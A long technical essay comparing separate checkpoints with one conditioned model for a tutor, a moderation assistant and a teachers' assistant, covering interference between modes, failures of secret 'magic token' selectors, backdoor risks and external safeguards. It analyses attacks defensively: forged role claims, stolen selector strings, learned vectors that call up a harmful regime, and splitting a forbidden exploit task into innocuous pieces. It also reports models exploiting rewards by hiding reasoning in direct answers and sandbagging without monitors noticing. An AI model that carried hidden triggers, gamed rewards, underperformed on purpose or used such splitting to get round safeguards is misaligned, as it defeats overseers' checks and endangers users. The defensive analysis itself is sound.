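At the other extreme, *One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team) trains no separate models. It keeps an 8-billion-parameter model frozen and learns a set of vectors to add to its hidden states, starting from roles such as mathematician, doctor and sceptic. For each question, a small router blends a few of the vectors. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on five benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.3%, matching the best system of several conversing agents with roughly a twentieth of the tokens. Qwen3-8B reached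 71.5%, slightly below the best such system at 72.4%.

This is a good argument against running long conversations between agents, but not against separate checkpoints, which the experiment didn't include. Also, blending a mathematician with a doctor is harmless because neither role forbids what the other requires. Blending the tutor with the moderation assistant would be a serious fault in a router.

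### What three checkpoints cost

The most obvious drawback of separate checkpoints is memory. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 16 GB, so separate checkpoints for the tutor, the moderators and the teachers take 48 GB. An adapter like the one Peng and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 67 MB, so the main model plus three adapters would need only 16.2 GB, if adapters that small can hold the regimes.

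A server also needs a cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of each open conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, or half a gigabyte for a 4,000-token conversation. A hundred such conversations take about 52 GB, more than the weights of all three checkpoints. The company needs this memory whether or not the roles share weights.

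How much the extra weights matter depends on traffic. Suppose the company's three products need 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of a server's capacity. With a shared checkpoint, one server could handle all the traffic. Three separate checkpoints would need either three mostly idle servers or one with enough memory for all three checkpoints. If traffic grows a hundredfold, the products need 20, 30 and 10 servers, and the total is 60 either way. Rounding each product up to a whole number of servers can add at most two servers for three roles, however large the total. The extra memory therefore stops mattering once each product keeps several servers busy.

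This assumes steady demand. If children use the tutor after school and moderators are busiest at night, a shared checkpoint can serve both from the same machines. With separate checkpoints, the company has to load a different model as demand shifts or pay for machines that sit idle for part of the day.

Training a checkpoint for each role doesn't multiply the training time by the number of roles, because they can share the early stages, which take the longest. On the larger Olmo 3 Think model's schedule, one role takes 56 days, and three would take about 74 if only the nine days after pretraining were repeated. Most roles would probably need fewer than nine days each, since Think's schedule also included training for long reasoning.

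Separate checkpoints don't necessarily triple the testing, because a switchable checkpoint also needs a full set of tests for each regime, plus tests for leakage between them. The company has to repeat all of these after every update to a switchable checkpoint, whereas with separate checkpoints it only has to retest the model it changed.

The greater burden is keeping the models consistent. If an engineer fixes an error in how the tutor explains fractions, the teachers' assistant still has the old error until somebody fixes it there too. Over a few years, the company could end up with three models that give different answers on matters their guidelines never mention. Separate training can also make one model unexpectedly worse than another at some tasks, and teachers will want an explanation if their assistant gives worse answers than the pupils' tutor. Willison asked both July versions of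 the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and the thinking version did noticeably worse, though one drawing proves little.

Each request also has to reach the right checkpoint. If the tutor and the moderation tool are separate applications, each can call its own model. A company that puts several roles behind one chat window needs a router, and a router that is right 99% of the time misdirects 1,000 of every 100,000 messages. A wrong selection is just as possible with a switchable model, but correcting it in the middle of a conversation takes more computation with separate checkpoints, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to process the whole conversation again.

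The company can also let related roles share a checkpoint and give the others their own. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training systems of agents, supports this arrangement. It describes full separation as best for specialisation but as requiring more memory, computing time and training. The tutor and the teachers' assistant have enough in common to share a checkpoint, which would leave only the moderators with a separate one and reduce the total size of the weights from 48 GB to 32 GB.

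### Models sold for one role

Cloud providers already sell models built for a single job. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* lists models that only translate, transcribe speech or rank search results. In September 2026 it added a preview of a decision model for tasks such as content moderation and routing customer requests. This model sorts, scores and answers yes-or-no questions, and gives a probability for each result. Alibaba's stated reason is that businesses make such decisions very often.

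Security is a less clear case. The same list presents security work as one strength of general models such as GLM-5.3, which can find vulnerabilities in code, do ordinary programming and handle long tasks. A developer that wants to restrict access to the security abilities doesn't strictly need a second checkpoint, because it can release one model under two sets of safeguards.

The specialised models on Alibaba's list differ from its general ones in the task they perform, not in what they are allowed to output, so they are weak evidence that regimes need separate weights. They do suggest a way to divide the moderators' work. A decision model could check whether each post breaks the rules and pass only the uncertain cases to the moderation assistant, which would decode and explain the abuse in them. The decision model never writes to a user, so it needs no rule about printing slurs. It could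 also route messages in a shared chat window, with the company sending every message to the tutor unless the model rates it as almost certainly written by a moderator.

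## Do regimes that share weights interfere with each other?

Much of the case for separate checkpoints rests on the worry that regimes sharing weights will degrade each other. Supporters of a single conditioned checkpoint expect the tutor and the moderation assistant to benefit from each other's training, because most of what they need is the same. Qwen's split and its later return to merged models didn't settle the question, because other things changed each time. Nearly all the controlled experiments compare thinking and non-thinking modes.

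### Why sharing could hurt or help

A training step on one input changes weights that the model also uses for every other input. A toy model shows how this affects two roles that require opposite answers.

Let the log-odds of giving answer A instead of answer B be a + εb for the tutor and a − εb for the moderators, where a and b are trainable weights and ε measures how strongly the role label registers compared with the pasted message. A gradient step on a tutor example that raises a by 1 also raises b by ε, so the tutor's log-odds rise by 1 + ε² and the moderators' rise by 1 − ε². If ε is 0.5, the tutor's log-odds rise by 1.25, but the moderators' also rise by 0.75, towards the answer their assistant shouldn't give.

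A step of the same size on a moderator example then moves the tutor away from its goal. After one step for each role, the tutor is 2ε², or 0.5, closer to its goal than when it started. A tutor with its own weights would have gained 1.25 from its single step. If the label has a weaker effect, with ε at 0.1, the shared model gains 0.02 and the separate one gains 1.01, so the shared model learns about 50 times more slowly.

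The model still learns both regimes eventually, as the earlier calculation with role labels implied. Conflict between the roles slows their separation, so ending training too early leaves some leakage between them. When the same answer is preferred in both roles, sharing weights helps. At ε = 0.5, a moderator example about 7 × 8 gives the tutor 60% of the benefit that a tutor example would. Real networks can devote many weights to the role, so these numbers aren't forecasts for them, but the balance between conflict and agreement should still matter.

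### Three models from one base

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* comes closest to a direct test. Its researchers fine-tuned copies of two base models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 80,000 mathematics examples. One copy was trained only on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and another only on short, direct solutions. A third, the hybrid, was trained on a 5:4 mixture of the two and learned to switch between a thinking mode and a direct mode.

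MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and AIME24 has 30 much harder problems from an American school competition. "Tokens" is the average answer length.

| Model and mode | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking only | 86.7% | 4,341 | 33.3% | 12,325 |
| Qwen hybrid, thinking mode | 86.1% | 4,539 | 29.3% | 12,615 |
| Qwen, direct only | 53.1% | 430 | 2.3% | 583 |
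| Qwen hybrid, direct mode | 77.4% | 2,971 | 23.3% | 5,744 |
| Llama, thinking only | 85.5% | 4,079 | 40.7% | 11,786 |
| Llama hybrid, thinking mode | 72.2% | 6,152 | 10.0% | 13,850 |
| Llama, direct only | 21.0% | 510 | 1.0% | 632 |
| Llama hybrid, direct mode | 42.8% | 770 | 3.0% | 1,289 |

In direct mode on MATH500, the Qwen hybrid generated nearly seven times as much text as the direct-only model. It also used words such as "wait" and "hmm" about 65,000 times, while the direct-only model never did. The extra reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 points, so whether this counts as transfer or leakage depends on whether the user wants correct answers or chose direct mode to save tokens.

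The direct-only model is a fairly weak baseline, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's ordinary assistant of the same size, scored about 75% with answers of roughly 640 tokens. A brief, accurate direct mode was therefore possible, but neither dataset produced one.

The researchers' conclusion that hybrid training leaves thinking ability unaffected roughly holds for Qwen on MATH500, but the Llama hybrid lost 13 points on the same benchmark and three quarters of its score on AIME24. Some of this loss may come from the data, since the hybrid was trained on about 44,000 thinking examples and the thinking-only model on 80,000.

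The revised version of *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* drops Llama from this comparison but tests it with an improved recipe that uses 140,000 examples. Llama's thinking mode still scored 80.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.3% for a thinking-only model, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the gap. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, however, the hybrid scored 78.9% and the thinking-only model 67.0%. Phi-4 14B lost nothing on MATH500 and gained 23 points on the MMLU questions. A model whose modes share weights can evidently do worse than a thinking-only model on one test and better on another, although the larger dataset may account for some of the gains.

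Finished commercial models leak much less. In direct mode on MATH500, Qwen3-8B used 646 reflection words, under 1% of the 83,703 it used in thinking mode. The revised paper also reports that gpt-oss-20b, acting as a judge, found reasoning in 92–100% of Qwen3's direct answers. This probably overstates the leakage, because the paper's sample prompt tells the model to reason step by step and the judge might have counted an ordinary worked solution as reasoning. The published results don't include the judge's verdicts on an ordinary assistant for comparison.

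### What reduces leakage

The same researchers tested four changes to the training data or its order, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives MATH500 results before and after each change. The baseline is training on both kinds of example together.

| Change | Direct-mode tokens | Direct accuracy | Thinking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% | 83.2% → 86.6% |
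| Different questions for each mode (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% | 85.5% → 84.4% |
| Two direct examples per thinking example, instead of one (80,000) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% | 85.9% → 84.7% |
| Thinking examples first, then both kinds (80,000) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% | 85.9% → 85.9% |
| Thinking examples first, then both kinds (140,000) | 776 → 586 | 63.9% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 86.8% |

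More data had the largest effect, as we would expect from the toy model if the direct mode takes longer to separate. But the improvement was mostly in mathematics, the only subject in the training data. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, direct answers still averaged 4,583 tokens after 140,000 examples, compared with 775 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the same reason, a company that uses insults from chat messages to train its tutor not to use slurs should also test the ban on history lessons and song lyrics.

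Using different questions for the two modes shortened direct answers by about a third. This may not count against Gallego's method, which trains both regimes on the same prompt, because a dataset of fixed size covers twice as many questions when each appears only once, and that variety may have caused the improvement. Fine-tuning also shows the model only good answers, whereas a reversed preference pair shows it which answer to avoid under each selector. This result is not a good reason for the company to abandon reversed pairs.

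A larger share of direct examples helped up to a point. Going from two direct examples per thinking example to four didn't shorten the answers further, and it lowered thinking accuracy to 83.1%. On AIME24, thinking accuracy fell from 27.7% with equal shares to 20.6% at four to one. The total stayed at 80,000 examples, so the model also saw fewer thinking examples, and the drop in accuracy could come from that shortage, from interference, or from both.

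Training on thinking examples first shortened direct answers at every scale, but with fewer than 140,000 examples it also lowered their accuracy by 11 to 19 points. The researchers suggest that thinking examples produce large, dense gradients that outweigh those from direct examples when training mixes the two from the start. They call this the Interference Hypothesis and acknowledge that they haven't tested it. Length alone could produce such an imbalance, because a thinking answer here is roughly ten times as long as a direct one and so carries roughly ten times the weight if the loss counts every token equally. Zeng and colleagues' solvers and verdict-writers had a similar imbalance.

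The final recipe combines thinking-first training with 140,000 examples. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut direct answers on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. It also halved the length of answers to the MMLU science and mathematics questions, but direct accuracy there fell from 81.0% to 60.6% because the leaked reasoning had been helping the model answer correctly. For the company, the equivalent would be a tutor that stops printing slurs but also stops explaining insults properly, so a test of leakage needs to be paired with a test of usefulness.

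Leakage can also arise when a model chooses its own mode during reinforcement learning. Some developers give a higher reward for a correct direct answer than for a correct answer after thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes how a model can exploit this by marking its answer as direct and reasoning in it anyway. Developers usually counter this by limiting the length of direct answers. The paper sets a different limit for each question, based on the length of the final solution that the model writes after thinking. Length is easy to check this way, but there is no comparable measure of frankness, although a program can at least search the tutor's answers for banned words.

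### More direct answers, worse thinking?

In the ratio experiment, more direct data meant less thinking data. *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and Bloem, 2026) avoided this by holding the thinking data at 1,500 Olympiad-level problems. They added between 375 and 6,000 direct solutions to school-level problems, giving seven ratios of thinking to direct data from 4:1 to 1:4. At each ratio they trained with the thinking data first, with the direct data first, and with the two interleaved. They ran each of the 21 combinations three times and tested each mode on 375 problems.

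Averaged over the three orders, thinking accuracy fell from 22.4% with 375 direct examples to 18.9% with 3,000, then rose to 19.9% with 6,000. Direct accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. Adding direct data therefore lowered thinking accuracy somewhat, even though the model saw every thinking example each time, and it improved direct accuracy very little.

The order of training mattered less. Interleaving averaged 20.8% in thinking mode and 69.5% in direct mode, and thinking first averaged 20.2% and 68.7%. This is compatible with the benefit of thinking-first training in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, because the second stage there still contained thinking examples, while here it contained only direct ones. The best order also varied with the ratio. With four direct examples per thinking example, thinking first gave the highest direct accuracy of any combination, 73.7%.

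Cao and colleagues describe an inherent tension between the modes, citing a correlation of −0.58 between thinking and direct accuracy. That figure seems to come from results aggregated over the three orders. Across the 21 averages they publish, the correlation is only about −0.16, which is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

The experiment has other limits. The drop from 22.4% to 18.9% is about 13 problems out of 375. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, was already a hybrid, and the researchers trained only a small adapter, so the experiment measures how extra training disturbs two existing modes, not how a model first learns them. The researchers cut off thinking answers at 5,120 tokens. Qwen3-4B averages more than twice that on AIME24, which probably explains why it solved fewer than a fifth of these problems before the extra training, although a larger model nearly always solves them.

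### Training one regime can move another

Both studies mixed the two modes in their training data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found leakage when they trained only one mode. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics problems in direct mode and rewarded correct final answers. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems. Its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer.

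To check whether the model had instead learned new ways to solve problems that merely resembled its thinking mode, Zhu and colleagues identified the small part of the hidden states that best distinguishes the two modes in the original model. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced that part, at almost every layer, with the values the original model would have had. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. As a control, they replaced a part of the same size, chosen because it varied most in general, which removed 22%. Putting the trained model's values for the first part into the original model transferred half the gain. Each figure is based on 180 answers, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the control is large.

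They also multiplied the change in weights from training, as in the merging methods described earlier. At three times the normal strength, half the answers contained the marker that closes a block of private reasoning, although the direct-mode template had already closed that block. The original model never produced this marker in 1,260 direct answers. Accuracy rose as high as 72%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode.

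The switch between the modes depends mostly on a few attention heads. Qwen3's template selects direct mode by placing an empty reasoning block before the answer. When Zhu and colleagues masked this block from the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the 8B model's hidden states moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. Masking it from random heads moved them 3%. The heads that best reproduced the effect of reinforcement learning were among those 5%, so later training had apparently weakened the switch.

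A single training step that favoured correct answers moved the model towards thinking mode, even though the reward had no term for thinking. Among answers to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more often than wrong ones. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the answers to each question, the shift disappeared.

The same could happen to the company's checkpoint. Suppose that a year after release, engineers reward the tutor for explanations that children understand, and the frankest explanations score highest. Training could then pull the tutor towards the moderators' regime, even though the new data contain nothing from the moderators. A reward that also penalised slurs would counteract this, so the tutor would mainly be at risk of breaking rules that the new reward doesn't cover.

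Training one mode can also improve another. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with thinking and non-thinking modes. Its developers ran RLHF in both, then used reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode alone to make the model follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The model then followed such instructions substantially better in thinking mode too. Reversing the two stages gave much worse results. The interference the developers tried to limit was between the two training objectives, not between the modes. *TACLer* (2026) likewise argues for training the modes together. In its account, a model trained only in non-thinking mode may make up for the missing reasoning by writing longer answers, while joint training lets it compress what it learns from thinking into short answers.

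### From reasoning modes to preference regimes

The company's results are hard to predict from these experiments because the setups differ, but two of the differences suggest less leakage between preference regimes. First, both reasoning modes aim at the same correct answer, so a model that leaks reasoning often scores better, whereas labellers would mark the tutor down for printing a slur. Second, DPO uses rejected answers to push the model away from the wrong regime, and ordinary fine-tuning has none.

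Other differences suggest that the guidelines would be harder to combine in one model than the reasoning modes. The two modes can give the same facts and differ only in length, but the tutor's and moderators' guidelines require opposite content. A reasoning mode also affects nearly every sentence of an answer, which gives training many chances to teach the distinction, while the tutor's rule may affect only one word in a long explanation.

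A suitable test would compare one conditioned model with separate models trained on the same preferences. Gupta and colleagues come closest in an appendix, where they compare their single model, which reads objective weights from the prompt, with five specialists, each trained by online DPO at one fixed weighting. The single model had to cover every weighting with only as much training compute as two specialists, yet the researchers describe its results as comparable, so some learning probably carried over from one weighting to another.

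That is encouraging, but it doesn't answer the company's question. The specialists trained on one objective still scored highest on it, and the highest scores are the ones that matter for a product with a strict rule. Each result comes from one run of a small PaLM 2 model, with answers of at most 128 tokens. Gupta and colleagues also found that their method's lead over the others shrank once they penalised length. They measured average reward, which could stay high even if an occasional answer came from the wrong regime.

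No published comparison described here establishes whether opposed preference regimes interfere when they share weights. The magic-token models were trained on unequal amounts of data, and the cooperating agents had no opposed rules.

### An experiment that would settle it

The company could run the missing comparison with its own guidelines. It would start from one base model and collect the same number of comparisons for the tutor and the moderation assistant. Some prompts should draw opposite preferences, like the pasted insult, and others the same preference, like a question about fractions. The company would then train three arrangements:

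- **Separate:** one checkpoint per role, trained only on that role's comparisons.
- **Separate with shared lessons:** one checkpoint per role, which also sees the other role's comparisons wherever the guidelines agree.
- **Conditioned:** one checkpoint for both roles, trained on all the comparisons with a role label in each prompt.

The middle arrangement controls for the amount of data, since a conditioned model sees more than a checkpoint trained on one role. If the conditioned model beats the plain separate checkpoints but only matches those with shared lessons, its advantage came from the extra examples. If it does worse than the checkpoints with shared lessons, sharing weights hurt its performance. Every arrangement should get the same number of training passes over each comparison it uses, and equal tuning of β and learning rate.

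The experiment should also vary the share of conflicting prompts, perhaps from none to a tenth to a half. Interference from opposed targets ought to grow with that share. If the gap stays the same, something else is responsible, such as an imbalance in answer length. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would show whether extra capacity removes the problem. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

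The reward model used in training shouldn't score the test answers. A program can check whether the tutor printed the slur in any spelling and whether the moderation assistant gave the exact word. People would still need to judge whether each answer was useful. The test prompts should include subjects absent from training, where *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found the most leakage, and long conversations in which the role label is far from the latest message.

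Measuring rare failures requires a large test. Si and colleagues found about 0.6% of the wrong kind of answer in their safe regime, so the differences of interest may be fractions of a percentage point. An 80% chance of distinguishing a leakage rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4,700 prompts per model. Even if a model produced no slurs on 3,000 prompts, we could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, and a tutor that answers a million messages a month could still print hundreds of slurs.

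After the first round of tests, the company should train the conditioned model further on new tutor data alone, then test both roles again. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such an update may shift a boundary that held at release. If the tutor is a separate model, it also needs the second test, because the new data could make it franker.

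## Who may select a regime, and what happens when selection fails

Even if the tutor and the moderation assistant shared a checkpoint without interfering, the company would still have to control which regime applies to each message. The four approaches also differ on this question. If a checkpoint is trained on both roles, every server that runs the tutor and every copy of the weights also contains the moderators' regime. Selecting the tutor's regime leaves the moderators' regime unused but still in the weights.

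Selection can fail in several ways. The wrong person may make the choice, as when a child types "I'm a content moderator" and the model acts on the claim. A software fault may drop the selector or cut it short. The model may receive the right selector and still follow another regime. Or the selector may work correctly but select an untested regime. The table compares the four approaches on each failure, and on what a thief gets by copying the weights.

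| What goes wrong | Instructions in the prompt | Choice trained into one checkpoint | Added parts | Separate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong person selects | Users can write competing instructions | Users can imitate a readable label or reuse a stolen one | Typing can't load an adapter, but a server fault can | Typing can't switch models, unless a router relies on it |
| The selector is missing or damaged | The ordinary assistant answers | A mixture of regimes may answer | The main model answers | The request fails or goes to the router's default |
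| The model misreads the selector | Common when there are many rules | Rarer, but some leakage remains | Little to misread, but combined parts can interfere | No selector to misread, but a model can break its own rules |
| Nobody tested the regime | Every edited prompt may create one | Every new rule set or weighting may create one | Every new combination or strength may create one | New models and new prompts create them |
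| Someone steals the weights | No extra regime | Every regime | Only the parts stolen | Only the checkpoint stolen |

As the second row suggests, making the strictest regime the default is a simple precaution. If the main model is the tutor and an adapter makes it frank for moderators, losing the adapter deprives a moderator of a useful answer. The same fault would show a child a slur if the main model were the frank one and the adapter made it a tutor.

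False claims are a particular problem for instructions, because the company's rules and the child's message both reach the model as text. Newer models don't necessarily resist such claims better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authority more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. The company should therefore take the user's role from the login and never from the conversation.

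### When the magic token is missing or wrong

Si and colleagues tested what happens when a trained-in selector fails. They used the version of their magic-token model that had learned both American and Chinese safety policies, and gave it either the string for its safe regime, a random string, or no system prompt. The scores below use the same 100-point scale as before, with half marks for a refusal and none for a harmful answer.

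| Selector | English average | HarmBench | English jailbreaks | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct string | 97.45 | 96.00 | 94.30 | 95.13 |
| No system prompt | 93.97 | 89.83 | 87.40 | 91.51 |
| Random string | 90.83 | 84.83 | 83.35 | 88.27 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 60.33 | 69.05 | 73.66 |

HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests. With a failed selector, the model was safer on every measure than the model its developers started from, which gives some support to their claim that the fallback is safe.

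Si and colleagues attribute the safe default to Qwen3-8B's existing tendencies, but Qwen3-8B scored 12.5 points lower than their model did with a random string. The training itself probably moved the default, since two of its three kinds of answer were safe. But if half of the company's examples printed the slur, there would be little reason to expect a missing label to produce the tutor's answer.

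The averages are also consistent with a fair number of harmful answers. Because refusals earn half marks, a score of 90.83 could mean that 9.2% of answers were harmful and none were refusals, or that fewer were harmful and some were refusals. On HarmBench, at most 15.2% of answers were harmful with a random string and at most 4% with the correct one. Rates near these limits may be acceptable for an ordinary assistant, but not for a children's tutor.

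A copy of the permissive string with one character missing might still call up the permissive regime, and a test with random strings wouldn't reveal this. The company could add training examples with missing and damaged labels, all paired with the tutor's answers. It should also have the server reject any selector that isn't on an approved list, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't depend on what the model learned.

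### What a secret string protects

Si and colleagues rely on hiding the string from users to keep them out of the harmful regime. Eight random lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so someone trying 1,000 a second would need about 90 years to try them all. Guessing is therefore not the main danger for a hosted model.

A leak is more likely. The string could appear in a log file, or an employee could take it to another job. Replacing a stolen magic token takes another training run, while a company can replace a stolen password in a minute. Si and colleagues' two tests also don't cover a user pasting a stolen string into a message.

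Once a developer releases the weights, secrecy offers very little protection. Whoever runs the model writes the system prompt and has unlimited attempts to find a substitute for the secret string. Instead of guessing strings, an attacker could learn input vectors that call up the harmful regime, much as MOSAIC learns vectors for refusals. In this case the attacker might not need to search at all, because Si and colleagues' paper prints three example strings and links to the code and data.

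Keeping the harmful regime out of the weights wouldn't make an open model safe, since anyone with the weights can train away its refusals. A stored regime saves them that work, but this matters less when the training is easy, as it is for a model of 8 billion parameters.

The harmful regime doesn't have to be stored in the model that ships with the product. Si and colleagues want it for internal red-teaming, where it would generate attacks on the company's own systems. Anthropic does this with a separate model that has no safeguards, which it prompts to act as a human attacker.

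A string that secretly changes a model's behaviour can also be a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that conditional behaviour trained into a model this way could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Si and colleagues reply that their tokens are explicit instructions for secure, auditable systems, not covert triggers. The two differ in purpose and documentation, but the trained behaviour works in the same way, and a customer who receives only the weights can't tell whether they have a documented control or a backdoor.

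Ordinary testing can't rule out a dormant regime, because a model that has one can pass every test that lacks the trigger. Looking inside the model is more promising. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), as cited by Si and colleagues, found identifiable patterns in the hidden states of models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. But a regime that stays inactive throughout the inspection is harder to find than a pattern in a model that is misbehaving. Reading a model's written reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them.

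### One policy above the others

The company may eventually let schools and social networks write their own rules, within limits it sets. PACT, which the magic-token team published in February 2026, is designed for this. In this method, described earlier, the model labels a request before acting on it, and a global policy takes precedence over the customer's rules.

The model first checks each request against the global policy. If it finds one of the grave risks listed there, it skips the customer's policy and applies the global action, which can be to refuse or to guide the user towards something safer, but not to comply. Otherwise, it moves on to the customer's policy.

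The upper policy limits what the lower one may change, but the model learned this limit in training and no program enforces it. Si and colleagues added training examples in which somebody had set a global risk to "comply", and trained the model to refuse anyway. They call the result non-overridable. They also acknowledge that an attacker might use misleading text to change the label or hijack the reasoning, and that an early mistake carries through to the answer. If the model fails to recognise a global risk, it applies the lower policy, which was not supposed to govern such requests.

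Their results show that the limit is strong but not absolute. With only the global policy in place, the model answered 87.6% of WildJailbreak's prompts safely. In the tests with customer policies, it answered safely in 99.4% of the cases that triggered the global policy on the team's own benchmark, and in 83.3% on CoSApien. Only about 7% of requests triggered the global policy, which would be about a dozen on CoSApien, so the 83.3% may represent two failures. Both figures also seem to exclude the most worrying cases, because a dangerous request that the model failed to recognise wouldn't have counted as triggering the policy.

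The server can enforce part of this by checking each customer's policy for forbidden permissions before it reaches the model, and rejecting any policy that contains them. It can't guarantee that the model will label each request correctly, so the company would still want a filter on the answers.

A global policy can also be too broad. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, the model assigns a global risk label to a request for a speech that demeans an ethnic group's customs, and redirects the user. That is reasonable, but if the model gave the same label to the moderators' request to explain a slur, no customer policy could allow the explanation they need. The company should keep its global list short and test it on the moderators' real cases before fixing it in the weights.

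### Keeping the regime outside the model

The largest developers now also put part of the choice outside the model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

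Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small probe reads the model's hidden states in all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests, so Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 about as capable as Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks.

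Here the customer's account determines which regime applies, and the company can change an account's access without retraining the model. The classifiers can still block harmless requests or allow harmful ones. Anthropic says its new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than the old ones, but it still accepts some needless blocking to keep a wider safety margin.

An outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable's safeguards and never obtained a complete exploit from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help. Splitting up a request would be much easier against the tutor, since a child could ask for a slur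 one letter at a time.

An external filter can't supply an answer that the underlying model refuses to give, a limit that the CoSA researchers also ran into. A comparison in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved security workers. The company measured how often its models completed advanced cybersecurity requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

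| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system-level safeguards removed (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained version (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

OpenAI built this test to measure the drop in refusals, so it concentrates on requests that Sol tends to refuse. Daybreak Blue may make much more difference to everyday defensive work, where the filters were the obstacle. On this test, though, removing the filters gained half a percentage point, compared with 93 points from further training. Similarly, removing the company's filters won't help the moderators if the checkpoint itself won't print the slur.

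Anthropic can rely on filters because its underlying model will do much of the work the filters block. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test based on Firefox. But anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, without the classifiers. Someone who stole Sol's weights would get a model that still refused most of OpenAI's test requests until somebody retrained it.

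With Astra, OpenAI combines the two approaches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, describes a plan to open advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers and later to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI controls Daybreak access with identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, and since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys. Access granted this way is much easier to revoke than access through a secret string in the weights.

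OpenAI also trained a stricter regime into Astra that refuses a wider range of risky requests, and it applies this regime to accounts it considers high-risk. The provider controls this trained-in selector, and the regime it turns on is the more cautious one. If the setting were lost, someone using a high-risk account would still face Astra's ordinary refusals and any remaining filters, whereas a leaked magic token for harmful answers would let users get those answers. Storing several regimes in one checkpoint is therefore much less risky when the extra ones only add caution.

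### Testing every regime

A test result applies to a configuration, not just to the weights. Anthropic states whether each of its evaluations used Fable or Mythos, because a harmless result for Fable may come from the classifiers. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's cyber results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. The company would need separate results for the tutor, the teachers' assistant and the moderation assistant, each tested with the filters and prompts its users will have.

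The fallback needs its own tests. When Anthropic audited Fable together with its classifiers and replacement models, it found slightly worse behaviour on several measures because the older replacement models were less well aligned. Testing only the main model would have missed this change. The older models were also less able to help with dangerous tasks, so the practical harm may have been small.

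The company needs to test at least five conditions for the three products: each of the three regimes with its correct selector, a missing selector, and a damaged selector. At 3,000 prompts per condition, that makes 15,000 prompts. It also needs to test attacks in which users claim another role, paste a stolen label, or spread a forbidden request over several messages. It should measure usefulness in every condition to catch needless refusals like those that Feng and colleagues found with their safety bit.

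If customers can write their own policies, there are soon too many possible policies to test them all. Five risk labels with three possible actions each give 243 policies, and ten labels give 59,049. Si and colleagues' main test of PACT varied the action for one label at a time and left the others on "guide", so it provides little evidence about policies that permit several risks at once. The company could test a random sample of policies, but for a children's product it would do better to offer a short list and test every policy on it.

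The tests need repeating after changes to shared filters or routing, as they do after changes to shared weights. The server should accept only regimes that have passed, and record which one it used for each answer. If a slur reaches a child, the engineers can use that record to tell whether the server selected the wrong regime or the tutor failed to follow its rules.
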